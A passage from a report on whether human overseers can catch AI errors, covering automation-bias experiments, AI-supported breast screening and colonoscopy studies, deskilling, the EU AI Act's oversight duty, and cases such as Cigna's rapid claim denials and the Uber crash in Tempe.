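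In 2019, Green and Chen gave laypeople case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithmic risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Participants anchored on the score. Judges have experience that these participants lacked, so the experiment is better evidence of how a score can influence someone than of how much it influences courts.

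The best summary of the experiments is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small but clear loss, though it did better than people working alone.

The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together outperformed either alone, beating the people by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on advice about it. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a text. The losses were in tasks where they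 decided between options, such as classifying an image, and oversight of high-risk AI mostly involves decisions.

This comparison is demanding because a hospital doesn't always know in advance whether its tool or its radiologists will do better on next month's patients. In most of the experiments, the AI also only gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about arrangements in which the AI and the person do different parts of the work.

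Later studies haven't overturned this result, but they have changed its implications. AI systems now outperform people at more tasks than when the experiments took place, so more oversight happens under the condition that produced losses. The recent trials also cover language models, which give plausible arguments for their answers and which people can consult as they choose. The doctors in Pakistan had this freedom, but the wrong advice still lowered their scores.

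Better AI can also make people try less hard. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs for a software job, using AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one.

### Experts and novices on the same task

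According to the expert account, experts should catch more errors than other people. Few studies test experts and novices on the same cases, and their results only partly support this prediction.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, while doctors with less experience of X-rays did not. Despite the radiologists' scepticism, wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy in both groups, whatever the label.

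Experience seems to help somewhat. In another simulator experiment from 1998, pilots with around 440 hours of flying detected more failures of an automated system than non-pilots, although both groups became complacent.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* describes an experiment closer to the example in this report. Radiologists, less experienced doctors and trainees from ten countries reviewed 50 head CT scans in three sessions, each under a different condition. The paper's conclusion is that people lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. That is a problem for anyone who wants an expert mainly because she will disagree with the AI. An expert may have better reasons to disagree, but she is also more confident when she is wrong.

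This is compatible with the expert account, because someone who can't read a head CT could correct the tool only by guessing. But a hospital can't infer from a radiologist's qualifications that she will catch the tool's errors.

### What people did in the breast-screening trials

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, in which Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

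AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds, many of which better screening would have caught. Their 2026 results show 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that AI support was no worse.

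These radiologists had a different job from the overseers in the experiments above. They read the mammogram and decided whether the woman needed further tests, as they would have done without the software. Nobody asked them to check a list of the software's verdicts for mistakes. The software mainly determined how much human attention each image received, assigning the second reader to the images where a second reading was most likely to matter.

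In PRAIM, a German study of about 460,000 women, software checked radiologists' judgments after they had made them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. These alerts led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. PRAIM is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because radiologists chose when to use the software, but its results were similar. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without.

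Neither study measured how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught. If the Swedish software gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist had to find it alone, and the published totals don't show how often she did. The trials satisfy the harm account and are good evidence that people and AI can work well together under a carefully designed procedure, but they don't support adding a person to an existing system and expecting her to find its errors.

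People have caught the mistakes of AI systems in some cases outside medicine. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine calling for tests of human oversight mentions drivers who took over in time when an autonomous car got into danger, and British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Both had evidence that didn't come from the system, since a driver can see the obstacle and a social worker may know the family. This seems to be a large part of why they succeeded.

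### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations of the AI's advice are the most popular remedy for missed AI mistakes, but one of the least reliable. The chest X-ray study was published in *Radiology* in November 2024, according to DOTmed's *Incorrect AI advice influences diagnostic decisions* (2024). Some doctors in the study saw the suspicious area highlighted (a "local" explanation), and others saw similar images from earlier cases (a "global" one). When the AI's advice was wrong, doctors were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Doctors trusted the AI more quickly when it pointed to a specific area, whether or not its advice was right.

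Cecil and colleagues also found in 2024 that explanations didn't reduce the harm from incorrect advice in personnel selection. In the experiment behind The Parliament Magazine piece, people practised with an algorithm for several rounds and were told how it worked, but they still didn't learn to disregard its poor recommendations. An explanation often makes advice more persuasive, which helps only when the advice is good. Overseers need information that helps them tell wrong advice from right, such as a note that the tool often mistakes calcium for blood in this part of the brain.

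Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before relying on AI, in an online experiment with 199 participants. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice to appear, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants disliked the most effective versions most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

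A radiologist who has to judge a scan before seeing the tool's answer must read the whole scan without help, which loses most of the time the tool could save. A hospital might therefore require this only for a random sample of scans and for the types of scan on which the tool has failed before. Judging first also won't prevent errors that a person would make without AI.

**Uncertainty displays** tell people how likely an output is to be right. In-Mind warns that people struggle to use exact percentages and suggests broad categories such as low, medium and high confidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a similar approach in a trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. The trial resembled their earlier one, with six cases, optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and serious errors in the advice on three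 of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light whose colour depended on how three other language models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice.

This is one of the more promising results, but it may not carry over to real use. The researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar data may make the same mistake and turn the light green. A doctor who has learned to rely on the light would then be worse off than without it. A useful next trial would collect ChatGPT's own errors and count how many the light flags.

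Aviation researchers have also tried training, with conflicting results. Some found that it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while others found that it did reduce errors of omission. The doctors in Pakistan were susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so the effect of the training is unknown.

### Why a duty to be aware of bias may do little

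Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier give several reasons to doubt that this will change much. The most immediate is that providers may treat this requirement as a duty to notify. The CT tool's provider could then meet it by adding a paragraph to the manual that warns radiologists not to rely on the tool too much, which would be easy to write and document.

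Awareness is also only loosely connected to the causes of the bias. Psychologists mostly understand automation bias as a problem of attention, which depends on factors such as fatigue, workload, task complexity and screen design. A hospital that halved the number of scans per shift would probably reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes, and that the Act's demand for *effective* oversight should carry more weight than the word "aware".

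The experiments mostly support them. The pilots in the simulator knew what they should do but did something else. Awareness can still help. In the University of Washington study, bias in participants' choices fell by 13% when they first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations. But that test concerns prejudice about groups of people, which is a different problem from a radiologist overlooking a bleed because the screen shows "normal".

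A provider who fails in this duty risks a substantial fine, but even a clear breach would be difficult to prove, because a single decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased. She may have agreed with a wrong output because the case was hard. An investigator would need many decisions to show bias, and re-enacting them as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what overseers had been told and at the time stamps of their decisions. Spending only three seconds on each scan would suggest bias, but spending three minutes would do little to rule it out, because an overseer can spend that time on the wrong checks, as the programmers did.

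The investigator also has to know what the right decision would have been. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives an example from hiring, in which the provider considers a system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have removed the difference. Without agreement on whether the output was wrong, an investigator can't show that the overseer was biased when she accepted it.

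A provider who fears liability for automation bias could design the tool so that people override it more, even when it is right. The Act does not mention bias against machines, so it gives the provider no similar reason to worry about these mistaken overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may reflect a deliberate choice to tolerate human error for the sake of human autonomy. Such errors can harm patients, for example through an unnecessary transfer to a neurosurgical ward.

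Article 14's duty to warn users about automation bias doesn't cover every system that can cause it. Under Article 6(3), some systems are not classed as high-risk because they only support a human assessment, and the provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. Article 14 doesn't apply to these systems, so their users needn't be warned, even though people can rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them.

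Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that providers would have to update their measures as the evidence changes. That would be an improvement and would already steer providers away from relying on explanations alone. Walter (2023) proposes the stricter rule that organisations should use human overseers only where tests have shown that they prevent harm in that setting. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. His rule fits the evidence better, but it needs a second rule for systems whose overseers fail the test, because removing the overseer and keeping a poor system would make things worse.

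### The study that would settle the matter

Almost all of these experiments used planted errors, simulated systems or far more errors than a working system would make. The missing study would follow overseers in their ordinary work with a real system whose errors occur naturally and at their usual rate.

To test this for the CT tool, the hospital could store the tool's original output for every scan, along with the radiologist's report. It would assign scans at random to two procedures, for example one in which the radiologist sees the tool's output immediately and one in which she records her own reading first. Independent experts would later determine the correct reading from the images and what happened to the patient, without seeing the tool's output or the report. The hospital could then calculate the hit rate and the false-override rate for each procedure, and compare the final reports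 with the tool's original output.

To detect a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 65% by the usual statistical standards, the hospital needs about 170 wrong outputs in each group. At an error rate of 2%, this requires 8,500 scans per group, or 17,000 in all. A department that reads 1,000 head scans a week would read that many in about four months, though it would need more scans if errors cluster on particular scanners or radiologists.

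Establishing the correct reading of each scan would take the most work. At six minutes a scan, one independent reading of all 17,000 would take 1,700 hours. The experts couldn't save much of this time by rereading only the scans on which the radiologist and the tool disagreed, because the tool's errors that she missed are in scans on which they agreed. But the study would need no planted errors, so it would put no patient at additional risk, and some patients would benefit when the experts found a bleed that everyone else had missed.

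Employers would find such a study much harder to run, because they would have to hire some rejected applicants at random to see how they did the job. Few employers are likely to agree to that.

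## Whether expertise lasts when the machine does the work

Even if a hospital ran that study and found that its radiologists catch most of the CT tool's errors, it would know little about how well its radiologists will catch them in ten years. According to the expert account, a professional should be in control because she could do the task without the system, a skill she learned by reading thousands of scans herself. If the tool takes over most of that reading, she may lose the skill from lack of practice, and her successors may never develop it because their job may not require it.

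*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a previously acquired skill through long disuse. Each decision to leave a task to the machine may be reasonable, but the harm comes from many such decisions adding up.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

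The operator's ability to take over fades because she no longer practises. She learned how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happened, and she recalls most easily the knowledge she uses often. Bainbridge warned that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

Watching is also tiring, and people do it badly. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace some of the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

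The automatic system handles ordinary disturbances, so the operator intervenes only in the hardest cases, when something unusual has happened and there is often little time. She then needs more skill than someone who runs the plant by hand every day, but she has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, whose operators hardly ever intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

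For the CT tool, this conflicts with the harm account, which favours having the radiologist review only the scans the tool marks as uncertain. In the earlier example, she would lose nine-tenths of her practice, including the normal scans she learned from to recognise a healthy brain.

### Out of the loop

An operator who has been watching an automatic system is often slower to take over than one who has been doing the task all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Its causes include lost skill and lost *situation awareness*. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

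In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system knew less about their situation and took longer to decide without it. People who had kept more of the decision for themselves lost less awareness. An experimental session is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so these effects seem to have come from the passive role alone.

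In real accidents, a lack of skill is hard to separate from a lack of time to understand the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew didn't recognise the stall. All 228 people on board died. French investigators pointed to the pilots' lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, but the crew also had only seconds to make sense of a situation that the autopilot had been managing for them.

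### The Polish endoscopists

The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark suspected polyps. From then on, the software was active on some days and off on others.

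The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI software arrived with 648 from the three months after, on days when the AI was off. The same 19 endoscopists did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies in which they found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

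Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes remain plausible. After the software arrived, a randomised trial determined which days had AI, but nobody randomised patients between the periods before and after its arrival, and no group of endoscopists worked through both periods without AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, but they didn't know why more than a third of patients were examined. They also had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out that endoscopists with fuller lists hurried.

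The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the rate without AI in the first. In pooled trials, such software raised detection by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the endoscopists in them had become less skilled at working without AI. That is possible, but a lower number of adenomas among patients in the second period would explain both low rates just as well.

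*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms and adds that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the number of advanced adenomas found, which didn't fall. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half. Larger growths are also easier to see, so a decline in skill might first affect detection of the small ones.

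In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a different interpretation, "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. The study can't confirm reallocation, because it shows that detection fell but not that anything else improved. Replying to the letters, three of the study's authors called the work "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly treats the finding as a signal that still needs testing.

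### Later studies

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It found no lasting change in how often they detected a polyp of at least 5 mm (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
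|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group's higher final figure mostly disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced group, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by using a tool they don't rely on. Like the Polish study, the trial had no separate control group.

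The Polish study also measured endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured endoscopists who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and fade once people stop using AI. That would be good for the endoscopists but would help less at a hospital that keeps its tool, because whoever takes over when the tool crashes will have been using it the day before, as in Poland.

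Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Detection without AI didn't decline, and endoscopists who were already good at detection improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Three years of ordinary experience could also have masked a loss of skill. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the examinations without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as those with it, and suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. If so, AI could worsen an endoscopist's work while she uses it, even if her unaided skill remains intact.

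There is less evidence from other professions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, says there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonography and that the concern comes from theory and from studies of other kinds of imaging. The colonoscopy studies make a short-term loss of unaided skill plausible, but they don't establish that it happens or how long it lasts.

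### Keeping the skill but losing the independence

Baum and Laux see a subtler loss in the intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger comes from years of working with a warning system. A test of unaided skill would miss this loss. They call her intelligence *hybrid* because the system's way of representing a case has become part of how she sees it. Their clearest example is a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display and sees tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see.

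The clinician is a less obvious example because the system can shape her judgement even when she isn't looking at a screen. She has learned to think in its categories, so switching it off doesn't restore her independence. She may be as skilled as ever or, if the system is good, even better at recognising the patients it was built to recognise.

Suppose the CT tool and a radiologist reading unaided each miss 100 of 1,000 bleeds. When she starts using the tool, 30 of the bleeds she misses are ones it also misses, so only 30 are missed by both. After five years she still misses 100 when reading unaided, but the tool now misses 70 of those too. Her test score hasn't changed, but the hospital misses 70 bleeds instead of 30, even if she reads every scan before she sees the tool's answer.

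Baum and Laux present this kind of dependence as a conceptual possibility and leave measuring it to empirical research. A hospital could start by tracking how far a radiologist's unaided errors overlap with the tool's. Practice without the tool may not help, since she would still be using the same categories. She would probably learn more from information the tool didn't shape, such as what surgeons found when they operated.

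### Where the next experts come from

The supply of future experts is a separate problem from deskilling, in which people lose skills they already have. *AI as Teammate* recommends countering deskilling by restoring the practice that the machine displaced. This remedy doesn't apply to a trainee who has learned anatomy and measurement only with AI, because she never practised without it. She may also be unable to recognise when the AI is wrong.

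Experiments with learners give some support to this worry. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Those who had AI help did better at first, but did worse once they had to work without it and were more likely to give up. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it, especially if they used the AI passively.

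Other results show that the design of the help matters. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. That study was retrospective and compared only six people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

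These findings may be less contradictory than they look. Polyp software marks a spot on the screen, but the trainee still has to steer the camera and decide what the spot is. A chatbot that writes the answer leaves the trainee much less to do. If so, automating junior work would do the most damage where it removes the whole task, for instance if the CT tool reported every normal scan and trainees no longer read them. None of these studies followed trainees until they became experts, so nobody knows whether an early disadvantage lasts.

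### Remedies and what they cost

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, and aviation has tried most of the proposed remedies.

Manual practice is the best-supported way to maintain expertise. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than long experience. In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 pilots could still control the aircraft well, even those who rarely flew by hand, but many struggled to keep track of their position or recognise a failed instrument. That result is less reassuring for radiologists, because reading a scan is more like those mental tasks than like steering.

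Radiologists could practise reading scans unaided without losing much time. If the tool cuts the time per scan from six minutes to four, it saves a department with 1,000 scans a week about 33 hours. Reading every tenth scan unaided would use a little over three of those hours. The tool can still check those scans afterwards, so the patients lose nothing. Colonoscopy is different because the software has to mark a polyp while the camera is passing it. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, about eight of every 100 patients examined without it for practice would leave with an adenoma that the software would have helped to find.

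Simulation lets people practise rare failures without risk to anyone, but they may learn the particular exercise rather than the general skill. In 2013, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots responded well when emergencies unfolded as in training, but much less reliably when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Simulation also takes people away from their work. If ten radiologists each train for two eight-hour days a year, they spend 160 hours in which they could have read 1,600 head scans.

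**Rotation** between work with and without AI spreads unaided practice among staff but doesn't create more of it. Long-haul pilots already take turns flying, but they get little landing practice because three or four of them share one landing per flight. A hospital that uses AI on every scan would have to set some aside to be read without it before rotation could give staff any unaided practice.

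Recurrent certification at least reveals a loss of skill. Airline pilots in Europe usually take a simulator check every six months. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, because good results with AI are weak evidence of what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people later did worse without AI than their performance with it suggested.

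But an audit of ordinary work includes too few cases to establish whether one person has kept their skill. To detect a fall like the Polish one by the usual statistical standards, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from one endoscopist before and 820 after, and the busiest endoscopist in the Norwegian trial did 325 in a phase. The audit could reveal a decline across a large department. To assess individuals, the hospital would need to test them on selected cases, but people are more alert in a test than at work.

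All of these remedies have a stronger basis in aviation than in medicine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI but cite no trial showing that such practice preserves skill.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This would control for changes in patients and workload. But a crossover trial works best if the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins, and researchers still want to find out whether lost skill comes back.

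A better design would randomly assign whole departments either to start using AI now or to wait for several years. Both groups would regularly do a block of cases without AI, so researchers could compare how unaided skill develops. These cases must be of the same kind throughout. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on exams without it, but the gap proved little because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes.

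Such a trial would need several times the 820 colonoscopies per group, because patients of the same endoscopist aren't independent observations. Detection rates among the endoscopists in Norway ranged from about 12% to 46% before they used AI. The trial should include trainees, and record how many errors people make and which of those errors the software makes too. It could also test the most promising remedy by randomly assigning some departments to scheduled practice without AI.

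Recruiting departments that have to wait for the AI tool may be the hardest part of such a study, since few hospitals will want to go without a tool they believe helps their patients. The longer researchers delay, the fewer departments will remain whose staff have never worked with AI.

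## Whether overseers have the time and authority to disagree

A radiologist who has kept her skill will still miss the CT tool's errors if the hospital gives her ten seconds per scan, and she may stop correcting them if her manager reprimands her for holding up the queue. Experiments provide little evidence about this, because participants usually risk nothing by disagreeing with the AI. Better evidence comes from real workplaces: an American health insurer, Poland's job centres, a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and a self-driving test car in Arizona.

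### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In two months of 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum. Cigna had a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a medical director signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files, and one doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

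At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take Cigna's doctors 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about two months' work for 80 full-time doctors. Cigna therefore couldn't have fixed the problem by asking its doctors to concentrate harder.

Cigna seems to have intended this speed. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases. A former executive who helped design the system said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its staff estimated this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. In another document, the company predicted that only 5% of patients would appeal.

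More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. One patient appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the same records and found the test justified because it had confirmed a deficiency. The reviewer's independence from Cigna may have mattered as much as the time spent on the case.

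Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and can't deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

That lawsuit has produced the clearest judicial statement so far on how little an overseer can do and still count as the decision-maker. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director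 pushes the button". The judge also let the patients argue that Cigna had broken a California rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He noted that, on the patients' account, a doctor with 1.2 seconds per request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

Under the ruling, whether a professional made the decision at all depends partly on how long they spent on it, although the licensed-professional laws set no minimum. At this stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue these claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx hadn't processed their requests, and they had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026,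 and the trial is set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Poland's job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated the category. People it rated as furthest from finding work were eligible for the least help.

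Unlike Cigna's doctors, the clerk met the person concerned, and she had the authority to change the category. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. Clerks said they rarely made changes because they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the software was objective.

This figure is often quoted as proof of rubber-stamping, but it depends on how often the software was wrong. Let *r* be the share of all outputs that overseers change. As before, *e* is the system's error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-override rate. Then

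r = e·h + (1−e)·f, so h ≤ r/e

The clerks changed 1% of the categories the software assigned. If the software put only 1% of people in the wrong category, the clerks could have corrected every error, but if it put 10% in the wrong category, they corrected at most a tenth of the errors. The clerks' own explanations make it more likely that they missed most of the errors.

The override rate can also leave out some disagreement. A clerk who thought someone belonged in a different category could have entered the answers so that the software produced that category, leaving no record of an override.

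Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. The Tribunal objected that the rules belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation, so it didn't decide whether the clerks' oversight was good enough.

### The child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

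A technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score, for instance because it counted a family's past contacts with the authorities as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They used data on about 11,800 reports from before and after the tool came into use. The errors were often small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

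Workers did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they shifted towards the riskier ones. They also departed from it more often when it was wrong:

- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.
- Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones, but for only 15% of the others in that range.
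- Workers declined 34% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 43% of those that shouldn't have had it.

The difference on the mandatory label, 43% against 34%, is fairly small. If most of the labels were right, it corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 2.4 for the radiologist in the earlier worked example. That comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because a correct risk score isn't enough to decide whether to investigate. The county may have investigated the family last month, or the caller may have described nothing serious, so some of the overrides that look mistaken were probably sensible.

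The workers may not have noticed any errors in the scores. Someone who gives some weight to the caller's account will automatically depart further from a score that conflicts with it. An overseer with independent evidence can therefore correct errors without detecting a fault in the system.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call and had the access and time to look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool didn't display the data behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying it might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

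Their study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these features mattered. It also doesn't measure how long workers spent on each report, although time is the feature a busy employer is most likely to cut.

### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in 2019.

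The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected an imminent collision, it waited one second before reacting, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had fitted to the car. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

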